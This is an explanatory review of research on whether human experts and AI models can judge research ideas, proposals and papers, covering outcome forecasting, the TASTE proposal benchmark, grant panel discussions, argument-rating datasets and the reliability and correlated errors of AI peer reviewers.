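Choosing between two methods is easier than predicting how much a change will help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and make changes to programs for eight small machine learning tasks from past competitions. Five recent models then predicted the score after each of 269 changes. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an *R*² of 0.49, meaning that its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the actual results. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes.

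The 82% is less impressive than it sounds. To get a mixture of outcomes, the researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. These instructions worked about 74% of the time, so a forecaster could do fairly well just by recognizing which changes were meant to make the score worse. All five models also underestimated large effects. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the apparent errors may be due to random variation in the results.

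An *R*² of 0.49, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.70 between predictions and results, is quite useful for choosing among many ideas. If results follow a normal distribution, the idea this model ranks highest will deliver on average about 70% of the gain of the best available idea. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave an AI research agent a model that predicted which of its candidate solutions were most promising. The agent then took about 15 hours to reach the performance that had previously taken 24.

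Extra knowledge of a project does not always improve a forecast. In Kanke's study, AI agents estimated the chance that each experiment they proposed would pass. An outside model that had read only the original paper and the short proposals was about as accurate, even though the agents had read more. Both were more accurate than predicting the average pass rate for every experiment.

### Do experts know when they can predict?

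Wen and colleagues' experts had to choose a winner for every pair, even if they thought the result was impossible to predict. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predictions about experiments in the natural sciences, also asked experts how feasible it was to predict each result. These experts answered 80% of questions correctly when they gave the highest feasibility rating and 5% when they gave the lowest. The AI models showed no comparable ability to identify which of their predictions were reliable.

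An expert with poor average accuracy can therefore still be useful if we ask only about the cases they feel able to predict. This would also make expert forecasts easier to check, since a record of past predictions would show whether someone's confidence was justified. The finding may not carry over to machine learning, where the reviewers of AI proposals were too optimistic on average.

### What a benchmark winner leaves out

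A benchmark shows which method scored higher, but not whether the problem was worth working on. The higher-scoring method counts as the correct answer even if nobody cares about the benchmark, the margin is too small to matter, or the method costs a hundred times as much to run. It also counts as correct even if the losing method contains the more important idea, which someone else later makes work.

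Some of the most valuable research has no benchmark. A paper may define a new problem, explain why a known method works, or show that a popular measure is misleading. Wen and colleagues excluded such papers, including those about rethinking or understanding a subject, because they had no winner to predict. A forecaster trained on the remaining papers does not learn to judge the excluded ones, and using it to choose projects could steer research towards problems that already have benchmarks.

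A clear score makes research easier, even when the problem is fixed. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight machine learning problems and had them design experiments, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. This measures judgment by its results, because someone who chooses better experiments will reach a given score with less computing time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

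They then repeated four of the problems with two other models, without telling the models how the result would be scored. The models had to devise their own measures of progress, and their efficiency fell by about half, though with only four problems this drop was not statistically significant. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that people were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest human participants measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while the AI model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

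### Which parts of research taste can we check?

The studies of human experts report results in different units, so the table converts each correlation into the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, using the same arcsine formula as before. Guessing gives 50%.

| Judges | What counts as success | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 reviewers, accepted papers | Citations after seven years | 52% |
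| NeurIPS 2014 reviewers, rejected papers | Citations after seven years | 57% |
| Reviewers of 19 human proposals | Overall review score after execution | 55% |
| Reviewers of 24 AI proposals | Overall review score after execution | 47% |
| Majority of five experts, 45 pairs of methods | Benchmark results | 49% |

All of these results are close to guessing, but the first two rows are much more precise because the others each rest on fewer than 50 ideas or pairs. Each row compares fairly similar items, such as accepted papers with other accepted papers. Experts would probably do better on a mixture of good research and obvious nonsense. The table gives little reason to think that experts can rank plausible ideas, but it doesn't show that their judgment is worthless.

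The choice of experiments is the easiest part of research taste to check, because an experiment takes hours or days and often produces a number. This let Jaffe and Sherburn compare people and models directly, and the best model outperformed the people. Checking the choice of ideas is slower and more expensive. A benchmark can show whether a method works, but reviewers still have to judge whether the resulting paper is good.

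The choice of problems is the hardest to check. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test it, since every participant received a problem, and a benchmark also takes the problem as given. Citations partly reflect it, because researchers cite work on problems they care about, but fashionable topics also attract citations. Zhong and colleagues compared AI proposals with what human researchers published next, and found that they matched much more often on the problem and its motivation than on the specific approach. This means AI models can pick problems that researchers are already pursuing. The comparison does not show whether those are the right problems, which may take decades to find out.

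## What makes reviewers agree more, and are they then more often right?

Besides averaging more scores, researchers who need reliable expert judgments have let reviewers discuss their differences, kept only the judgments that reviewers felt sure of, written detailed rubrics and asked narrower questions. Some of these methods raise agreement a good deal. It is harder to establish whether they also make reviewers right more often, because most of the studies compare reviewers only with other reviewers.

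### How TASTE collected its judgments

TASTE tests whether AI models can pick the better of two AI safety proposals, which requires pairs on which experts agree. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 infer what questions might have prompted these proposals, then write 80 new proposals for each of 45 questions. A series of filters kept three per question, leaving 135 proposals of about 280 words each.

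Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, four researchers to each question. They first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 something a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 the level of a full-time researcher. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and individually revised their scores and confidence.

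Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This is sensible because two people who have just persuaded each other will agree whether or not either has learned anything. The table covers pairs of proposals that answer the same question, excluding ties, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
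|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Under the arcsine formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores, compared with 0.29 for single reviewers at NeurIPS in 2014. The researchers' task was harder in one respect, because the three proposals for a question had all passed the same filters and probably differed less in quality than ordinary submissions do.

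### Did the discussion help, or only the filter?

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and confidence ratings together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Six of these 15 points come from keeping only the confident judgments, on which agreement was already 59% before discussion. Agreement on confident judgments was nine points higher after discussion, but agreement across all judgments was slightly lower.

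With samples this small, a difference of nine points or more would occur about three times in ten even if discussion had no effect. One researcher made 30 of the 58 confident judgments, and that person's agreement with outsiders was 62% on these, compared with 59% on all of their first judgments. For the other six researchers who ever reported strong confidence, agreement was about 75%, but they made only 28 confident judgments between them.

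The case for discussion is stronger when we look at large differences in score. But filtering on score gaps can raise agreement without anyone judging better, because it removes the close calls. For example, two NeurIPS reviewers with a reliability of 0.29 would agree on 59% of random pairs of papers. If we keep only the tenth of pairs on which the first reviewer's scores are furthest apart, the second reviewer would agree with the first on about 73%.

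If that were the whole story in TASTE, the filter would work equally well on the researchers' first scores. It doesn't:

| Confident judgments only | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, gap of at least 1 point | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| Same question, gap of at least 2 points | 46% (26) | 83% (18) |
| Different questions, gap of at least 1 point | 54% (1,072) | 64% (830) |
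| Different questions, gap of at least 2 points | 59% (270) | 79% (135) |

Agreement rises in every row, though the large counts for different questions are misleading because they reuse the same few scores in many combinations. The number of comparisons in the last row also halves, plausibly because discussion got researchers to withdraw strong opinions that rested on a mistake. The strong opinions they kept would then be sounder. If so, the researchers became better at knowing which of their judgments to trust, which would also explain why agreement over all judgments didn't improve.

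Baig and colleagues also checked whether averaging scores would have worked as well as discussion. They averaged each confident researcher's first score with their discussion partner's first score. Agreement with outsiders was 57%, no better than the 59% without averaging, and they conclude that discussion added something the two separate scores did not contain. They may be right, but this test is weak evidence either way, because a second, equally reliable score should raise agreement only from 59% to about 61%, too small a difference to detect in 44 comparisons.

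### How few judgments are left

Four researchers compared three proposals, two at a time, on each of 45 questions, so they could have expressed 540 preferences. After discussion, they scored the two proposals differently in 353 of these comparisons. They had strong confidence in 65 of those, and the scores also differed by at least two points in only 19 of the 65.

Nineteen pairs are too few for a benchmark, so Baig and colleagues added 147 pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored for different questions. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they randomly drew one outsider's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. This probably understates agreement a little, because the two outsiders may use the scale differently.

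Of the resulting 166 pairs, 114 contained at least one of the same four proposals, and one proposal appeared in 40. Baig and colleagues therefore limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Outsiders agreed with 77% of the labels on the 85 pairs where their scores were not tied. In their summary of the study, Baig and colleagues also give a stricter figure of 83%, which uses only outsiders who had scored both proposals but covers only 50 of the pairs.

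The 77% is not fully comparable with the 53% and 68%, because those two figures describe choices between proposals for the same question, while 74 of the 92 final pairs match proposals for different questions. The final figure also depends on a few proposals and people. The four most common proposals still appear in 40 of the 92 pairs, and agreement on the other 52 is about 70%. One researcher supplied 38 of the labels, three together supplied 79, and four of the ten supplied none. On 16 pairs, most of the outside comparisons went against the label.

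Two other choices may have made agreement look higher. Baig and colleagues measured agreement on the same judgments they used to justify their filters, and a new group of researchers might agree less. They also left out judgments on 24 further questions, which they had collected from four of the researchers with a slightly different way of generating proposals. They considered these judgments lower in quality because agreement was much lower, but excluding data for that reason raises the agreement in what remains.

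The 92 pairs still have some use, because a model that can't recognise the proposals that several experts clearly prefer is unlikely to do well on harder pairs. But for most pairs in the original collection, these researchers had no verdict that outsiders would reliably confirm.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Recordings of the discussions give a rare view of the reasons behind the scores. Baig and colleagues had the model Claude Fable 5 summarise the transcripts and assign one main cause to each of 129 disagreements. The last column of the table is an assessment of what could resolve each kind of disagreement.

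| Main cause | Share | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | An experiment |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | A decision about what matters most |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading or discussion |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Discussion or a literature search |
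| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| Unclear how well the proposals answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other causes | 19% | |

Discussion can correct misreadings and gaps in knowledge, which make up about a quarter of disagreements. In these cases one reviewer has made an error, the other can point it out, and either can check it in a minute against the text or an earlier paper. Reviewers who come to agree this way are more often right.

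The two largest causes of disagreement, which together account for 44%, are different because reaching agreement may not make reviewers more accurate. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise and nobody has run the experiment, neither knows the answer. One may still win the other over by being more persuasive or more senior, but that doesn't make the winning view any more likely to be correct. If they disagree because they weigh importance and novelty differently, there may be no error to correct.

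One pair of researchers disagreed over two proposals about detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The first researcher preferred the simpler study, a direct check of whether jailbreak methods leave detectable traces, because it would lay a foundation for later work. The second found it unoriginal and preferred the other, citing research that made its approach look promising. After talking, they understood why they disagreed, and the first researcher now scored the proposals equally, but both kept their original order of preference.

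Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies give researchers proposals from their own narrow speciality, since differing expectations about facts caused so much disagreement. Specialists would probably agree more, partly because they know the evidence better and perhaps partly because they share the same assumptions.

### How AI models did on the same pairs

Baig and colleagues asked 19 AI models to predict the labels of the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59%. The lowest score was 41%. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% around 95% of the time, so no model was clearly better than chance. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best score would have been about 60% on average.

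Some results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and it got 69% of the pairs from different questions right when it could see the questions. But it got only 31% of the 18 pairs from the same question right. The models' explanations suggest this was because they tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs.

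The ranking of models is also sensitive to how they are tested. In the main test, the models had to predict a particular researcher's preferences. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% at this but 62% when asked for its own opinion. Kimi K3 reached 66% when it could also read the researchers' scores and comments on other proposals. When models had such examples, their explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a researcher liked.

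Baig and colleagues conclude that models judge proposals worse than researchers do. Readers objected that the comparison was unequal, because the researchers had talked to a colleague and the models had not. Researchers working alone had agreed with one another barely more often than chance. Baig and colleagues replied that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a simulated conversation. They accepted that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. They had left out this qualification because each label took only two people and less than an hour.

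The reply is only partly convincing. A model can catch its own misreading by thinking longer, but that won't help it recall a paper it doesn't know, which a colleague could point out. It would be fairest to compare the models with the outside researchers' first scores on the same 92 pairs.

A second objection was that neither the researchers nor the models had what they needed to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models reasoned fairly briefly and could not search the web. A side experiment in the study supports this objection. Researchers compared longer proposals, some based on human work, without rating their confidence or discussing the proposals, and agreed only about half the time. Baig and colleagues concluded that these researchers would have needed both more time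 and a discussion.

### Grant panels that agree only with themselves

Funding agencies have relied on panel discussion for decades, and the reviewers who take part mostly like it. Those surveyed by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, said it clarified differences of opinion and informed panel members who had not been assigned the application. Some complained that the focus was uneven and that some colleagues hardly took part.

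Experiments with more than one panel are less encouraging. In a 2012 study, Fogelholm and colleagues randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels and gave both the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. Pier and colleagues report that discussion did not make the scores more reliable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* likewise concludes from earlier work on panels that discussion reduces disagreement among the individual reviewers but does not make the final score more reliable overall.

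In Pier and colleagues' own experiment, four panels scored cancer research applications. Discussion brought reviewers within a panel much closer together, while the panels moved apart. At the US National Institutes of Health, three assigned reviewers lead the discussion and then the whole panel votes. When Pier and colleagues included everyone's votes, agreement between panels was −0.05, which is no agreement. The panels also tended to move furthest apart on the applications where reviewers within panels converged most, though this correlation of about 0.6 rests on only 20 data points.

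Video recordings of the meetings suggest how this can happen. In one panel, all three assigned reviewers announced a final score of 4 on the agency's nine-point scale, where 1 is best. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that a 4 was a very good score. One reviewer changed to a 5, and the other two followed at once. The chair had commented on what a 4 means without adding any facts about the application. A panel with a more lenient chair might have left the score at 4.

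Pier and colleagues counted 71 moments when reviewers justified a score or challenged someone else's. Panels with more challenges also had more changed scores, but there was no such pattern for reviewers' explanations of their own scores. Four panels are too few for this to be more than a hint. Still, the agency's rules seem likely to encourage conformity. The assigned reviewers announce their final scores, and everyone else is expected to stay within that range or tell the panel they have gone outside it.

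In the model used earlier, when a panel settles on its own reading of the scale, its members' separate errors become a shared error. Their scores move closer together, but scores from different panels vary as much as before. TASTE found a similar pattern over all judgments, where pairs that had talked agreed with other pairs no more than individuals had agreed with each other. Agreement between pairs rose after discussion only for the confident judgments.

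### Judging one argument at a time

Another approach is to ask reviewers an easier question. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents LMCA, a collection of arguments on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, where nobody can look up the answer. Cooper and colleagues observe that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but people on both sides often agree that a particular argument is important or weak. They therefore ask raters to judge a single objection to a given text, not whether the text's conclusion is true.

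One of their examples is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only states what someone believes. A second objection is that the other premise contains the moral claim, since anyone who says that all her beliefs are true also endorses her moral beliefs. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. They could agree about both objections without settling whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is".

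Raters follow a rubric with seven scores. The main ones measure how central the attacked point is to the text, how much the objection weakens that point, whether the objection's claims are correct and whether it is clear. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the team's announcement of an early version, says that each rating took at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. Cooper and colleagues put the average for a short text and objection at about 5 to 15 minutes, similar to the time researchers spent on a TASTE proposal.

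Cooper and colleagues measured how closely raters agreed by having four people independently rate 52 objections and two others rate part of the set. The raters then spent seven to eight hours discussing the results, and were told not to change a score just because others disagreed. Before discussion, a rater's scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the rater. Afterwards the difference was 0.06 to 0.07. All but three of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less.

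Much of that improvement may not need a discussion. Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings before she saw any other reviewer's, using some AI ratings for comparison. Her average distance from the final consensus fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She found the AI ratings much less helpful than looking again. The consensus includes her own final scores, which makes her look slightly more accurate than she was, but a second reading takes much less effort than a meeting and exposes nobody to pressure from colleagues.

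The three remaining disagreements were about how to interpret a text, how compelling an intuition was, and whether a text had already accounted for an objection. Interpretation was the most common problem overall. Raters often had to decide whether a vague objection, especially one written by an AI model, had made a good point or only hinted at one.

By August 2026, the dataset had 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports each model's result as the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, estimate that a perfect judge would reach only about 0.85, because the human ratings contain noise. No model had come close to that by August 2026. If the noise is independent, this ceiling is the square root of the ratings' reliability,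 so their reliability is about 0.72, compared with 0.29 for a single NeurIPS reviewer.

Part of this large gain in agreement probably comes from differences between the two settings other than the narrower question and better rubric. The dataset mixes excellent objections with many hopeless ones, and raters agree more easily when quality varies widely. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that an AI model trained on the ratings improved mostly at recognising poor objections. The raters also worked closely together and knew each other's standards, and a philosopher from another tradition might disagree with all of them. Cooper rated nearly every argument, and the team wrote some of the strongest objections itself. The rating form hid where an objection came from, but raters could often tell.

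A rubric is not enough on its own either. TASTE had one, with separate scores for a proposal's direction and its approach, but agreement among its researchers still began near chance. The more important difference is probably that LMCA never requires a final verdict. Someone choosing research projects has to give one, which means weighing a strong objection to the method against the importance of the problem. Differences in how researchers weighed the two caused a fifth of the disagreements in TASTE.

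### Has anyone tested these remedies against outcomes?

TASTE, the grant experiments and LMCA all compared reviewers with one another. No other comparison was possible for LMCA, because it deliberately covers questions whose answers nobody can check. A high ceiling on LMCA shows that careful raters can score consistently, but not that people who rely on highly rated arguments reach true conclusions more often. Cooper and colleagues assume that they do, mainly because people usually approach such questions by weighing arguments.

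Filtering by confidence has the best evidence from outcomes. The natural scientists in the SciPredict study were far more accurate about results they considered predictable. Among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014, reviewers' confidence also predicted citations better than their quality scores did, though clear writing may explain that. Majority voting did badly when Wen and colleagues tested it on benchmark results.

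These studies include no such test of discussion. Running one for TASTE would mean carrying out the proposals, each of which describes a project for two people over four months. Completing all 50 in the benchmark would take about 33 years of one person's work, and experts would still have to judge which results mattered.

An easier test could start from the disagreements. When two researchers differ because one expects a technique to generalise and the other doesn't, they could write down their predictions before and after they talk, and someone could run the one experiment that tests whether it does. If discussion improves judgment, the later predictions should be closer to the result. This would cover only the 23% of disagreements that are about facts of this kind, but they were the largest group, and gathering more opinions would not settle them.

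## Can AI reviewers settle what human reviewers cannot?

Making NeurIPS scores reliable would take about ten human reviewers per paper, and no conference can find that many. AI models could supply the reviews cheaply. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), which compares six AI reviewers on the same papers, puts the cost of 23,652 reviews at about $1,380, or 5.8 cents each. But ten AI reviews can replace ten human ones only if the models judge papers about as well as people do and make different mistakes from one another.

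### What agreement with experts can show

Clanuwat (2026) points out in *Beyond Imitation* that most evaluations of AI reviewers measure how well the AI imitates human reviews. A model that agrees with experts as closely as they agree with each other may be as good as an expert, better than one, or wrong in the same ways as the experts.

Suppose that 15% of the variance in a human reviewer's scores comes from the quality of the papers, 15% from errors that all reviewers share, and 70% from noise. Two reviewers' scores will then correlate at 0.30, about the level estimated for NeurIPS in 2014. Here are three imaginary models that all agree with a reviewer equally well:

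| | Model A, like another expert | Model B, better | Model C, wrong in the same ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its score variance due to quality | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Share due to the reviewers' shared error | 15% | 0% | 60% |
| Share due to noise | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Correlation with one reviewer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Correlation with the average of very many reviewers | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
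| How often it picks the better of two papers | 63% | 78% | 50% |

Judged only by agreement with human reviewers, each model appears as good as a human reviewer. Yet B picks the better paper far more often than a person would, and C does no better than chance. Comparing the models with more reviewers doesn't help distinguish them, because it raises all three correlations by the same amount. Someone who tested both B and C would find that they don't agree with each other at all, but wouldn't be able to tell which one was at fault.

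A worse judge of quality can even agree more closely with human reviewers than a better one does. In this example, a perfect judge of quality would correlate with a human reviewer at 0.39, whereas a perfect imitator of the reviewers' common opinion, including its errors, would reach 0.55. Developers who train a model to match human scores are training it to imitate that common opinion.

### Comparing a model with an average

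Agreement figures are also easy to misread. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that write research proposals, and used AI judges to score the proposals. The judges' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with averaged human scores, while two people's scores correlated at 0.56. An average is less noisy than one person's scores and therefore easier to correlate with, so these similar figures don't show that the AI judges did as well as a person.

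If each average came from two people, its reliability would be 0.72 by the Spearman–Brown formula, and a third person would correlate with it at √(0.56 × 0.72), or about 0.63. The models would correlate with a single person at only 0.45 to 0.52, compared with 0.56 between two people, so on equal terms they did somewhat worse than a human rater.

Comparing a model and a person against the same target is fairer. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), one human reviewer's scores correlated at 0.23 with the average of two others' scores, while Claude Opus 5.5's correlated at 0.44. The model predicted the other two reviewers' average score much better than a fellow reviewer did.

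The model still had some room to improve. The correlation of 0.23 between human reviewers implies that a single reviewer's reliability was about 0.18, so a judge who perfectly captured the reviewers' common opinion would correlate with the average of two reviewers at about 0.55. The low human figure doesn't seem to be a fluke, since one reviewer correlated with the other two at 0.20 across ICLR 2027. Once a model reaches the 0.55 ceiling, its agreement score can't show whether its judgment is still improving.

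Other AI judges fall further short. *GROUND, ITERATE, TRACE* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges of novelty against the expert ratings from the 2024 study of human and AI ideas. The judges' scores correlated with the expert ratings at 0.36 to 0.39, well below the ceiling of about 0.67.

### How many people is a panel of models worth?

Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. The conferences' records let Mueller compare the models with people at four stages: the first reviews, the authors' replies, the discussion and the area chair's decision.

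Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, and Kimi K3 did best. But a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

The earlier formula for judges with correlated errors gives a rough estimate of the correlation. If each model alone is worth one person, eight models are worth 3.0 people when their errors correlate at 0.24, and 2.4 people when they correlate at 0.33. With correlations in this range, no number of similar models would be worth more than about three or four people.

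Other tasks show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on questions that each had answers from 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between models.

Mueller tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models, pointing out weaknesses that the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. An earlier result may explain why diversity didn't help. Garg (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even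 when they came from different companies and had different designs. A conference that picks the best model from each company is therefore picking models that tend to make the same mistakes.

*THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Similarly, members of each grant panel converged, but separate panels did not.

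In another experiment, nine models acted as area chair. When they read AI reviews, all nine went against the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of that gap was inevitable because the conferences had based their decisions on those same human reviews.

### Shared error or shared insight?

In Mueller's study, an "error" is a departure from what human reviewers said. If all eight models marked a paper down for a real flaw that the reviewers had missed, that would count as a correlated error.

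Eight imaginary models of type A, each with its own noise, would match the reviewers' common opinion as well as eight people would. Eight of type B would match it only as well as two people, because they all lack the reviewers' shared error. Eight of type C would also match it only as well as two people. But the type B panel would pick the better of two papers 91% of the time, and the type C panel 50%. So Mueller's result makes it unlikely that AI reviewers are like additional human reviewers, but it doesn't show whether they are better or worse.

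Some evidence suggests that much of what the models share is error. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, three of the six reviewers were lenient, rating at least 96% of 150 papers a weak accept or higher, though ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions in 2026. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that models also draw many of their criticisms from the appendix, which conferences often don't require reviewers to read. Neither tendency seems to reflect superior insight, although an appendix can contain a fatal mistake.

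Mueller also found that all eight models together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. But Liu, Guo and colleagues found that the 2021 NeurIPS committees also missed about two thirds of each other's points. The two results can't be compared directly, because the studies matched criticisms in different ways and eight reviews have more chances to mention a point than three or four. Still, Mueller's figure doesn't show that models overlook more than people do. Mueller's main measure also gave the models no credit for valid points that only they had raised.

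### Does a model give the same score twice?

A model can review the same paper repeatedly with no memory of its earlier verdict, so it is easy to measure how much its verdicts vary. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Auckland had several models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent, giving the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for a little over 30%.

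Voss considers even a one-point change between two reviews of the same paper a basic failure, which is too harsh. Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. A model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would pass it at GPT-6 Sol's rate, if all papers were equally easy to score consistently. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. At ICLR 2026, human reviewers' highest and lowest scores were at least four points apart for half the papers, although this compares different people rather than one person's repeated scores.

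How consistently AI reviewers score the same work depends heavily on the model and the task. *Style over Substance?* (2026) repeated each review ten times and found that scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for steadier models such as GPT-5.5, but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), two AI judges each graded 52 attempts at open research problems four times. One gave the same grade all four times for 86.5% of the attempts, and the other for only 57.7%.

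An AI reviewer's ratings may be consistent and still be of little use for judging papers. The most consistent reviewer in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Jev, changed its rating in only 5% of repeats, but it rated 99% of the papers a weak accept or higher.

Running such a model again and averaging the results doesn't help much. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) averaged up to five ratings per paper from GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model that saw only the abstracts. With a pass mark of 6, agreement with the real decisions stayed at a kappa of about 0.05, however many ratings were averaged. The extra runs removed noise, but the model's ratings were still far too high. A conference could correct for general leniency by ranking the papers instead of using a fixed pass mark, but it couldn't correct the ranking itself if the model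 overrated the same papers every time.

### What happens when human reviewers use AI

Conferences have so far mostly considered AI as an aid to human reviewers. ICML banned AI from reviewing in 2025. In 2026, when it had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers, the conference introduced two policies. The conservative policy kept the ban. The permissive one let reviewers use a language model to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, assigned the policies at random for some of the papers and reviewers.

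The policy made almost no difference to the verdicts. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The extra length explained part of the difference in ratings.

The experiment tested the effect of a rule that many reviewers broke. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive policy. If the answers are accurate, the policy changed the behaviour of about 69% of reviewers, and the effect of using AI would be about 1.4 times the measured effect, which is still tiny. But even the permissive policy didn't allow reviewers to use AI to judge papers, though 36.5% of reviewers under it reported a use that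 it prohibited. The experiment therefore suggests that AI help with reading and writing does little harm, but it doesn't test whether a model's opinion of a paper is any good.

Reviewers' opinions may also be becoming more alike, which average scores can't show. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measured how often reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism. The overlap rose from 11.6% at ICLR 2026 to 21.2% at ICLR 2027. This was not an experiment, so the cause is uncertain, but the obvious explanation is growing use of the same few models. If so, reviewers are agreeing more because they consulted the same source, which makes their scores less informative for the same reasons that apply to AI panels.

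It would also spoil human reviews as a standard for testing AI, since a model could score well by agreeing with what other models contributed to those reviews. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 matched recent reviewers so closely. The study of appendices used no human reviews from 2025 or later because of this risk.

### Checking criticisms instead of scores

Checking an AI reviewer's specific criticisms removes much of the uncertainty. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of papers in Nature and its sister journals. They judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. Comparing the AI reviews with human ones would have left out these points or counted them against the model.

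The same study shows that a second AI reviewer adds less than the first because AI reviewers repeat each other more often than human reviewers do. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer and 3.4% for two humans. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI reviewer therefore barely reduces the variety of its criticisms. Three AI reviewers covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticised, but only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms.

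Planting errors in a paper makes it possible to test reviewers without relying on anyone's opinion of the paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 of them and the worst caught 30, while all the systems combined caught 93. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

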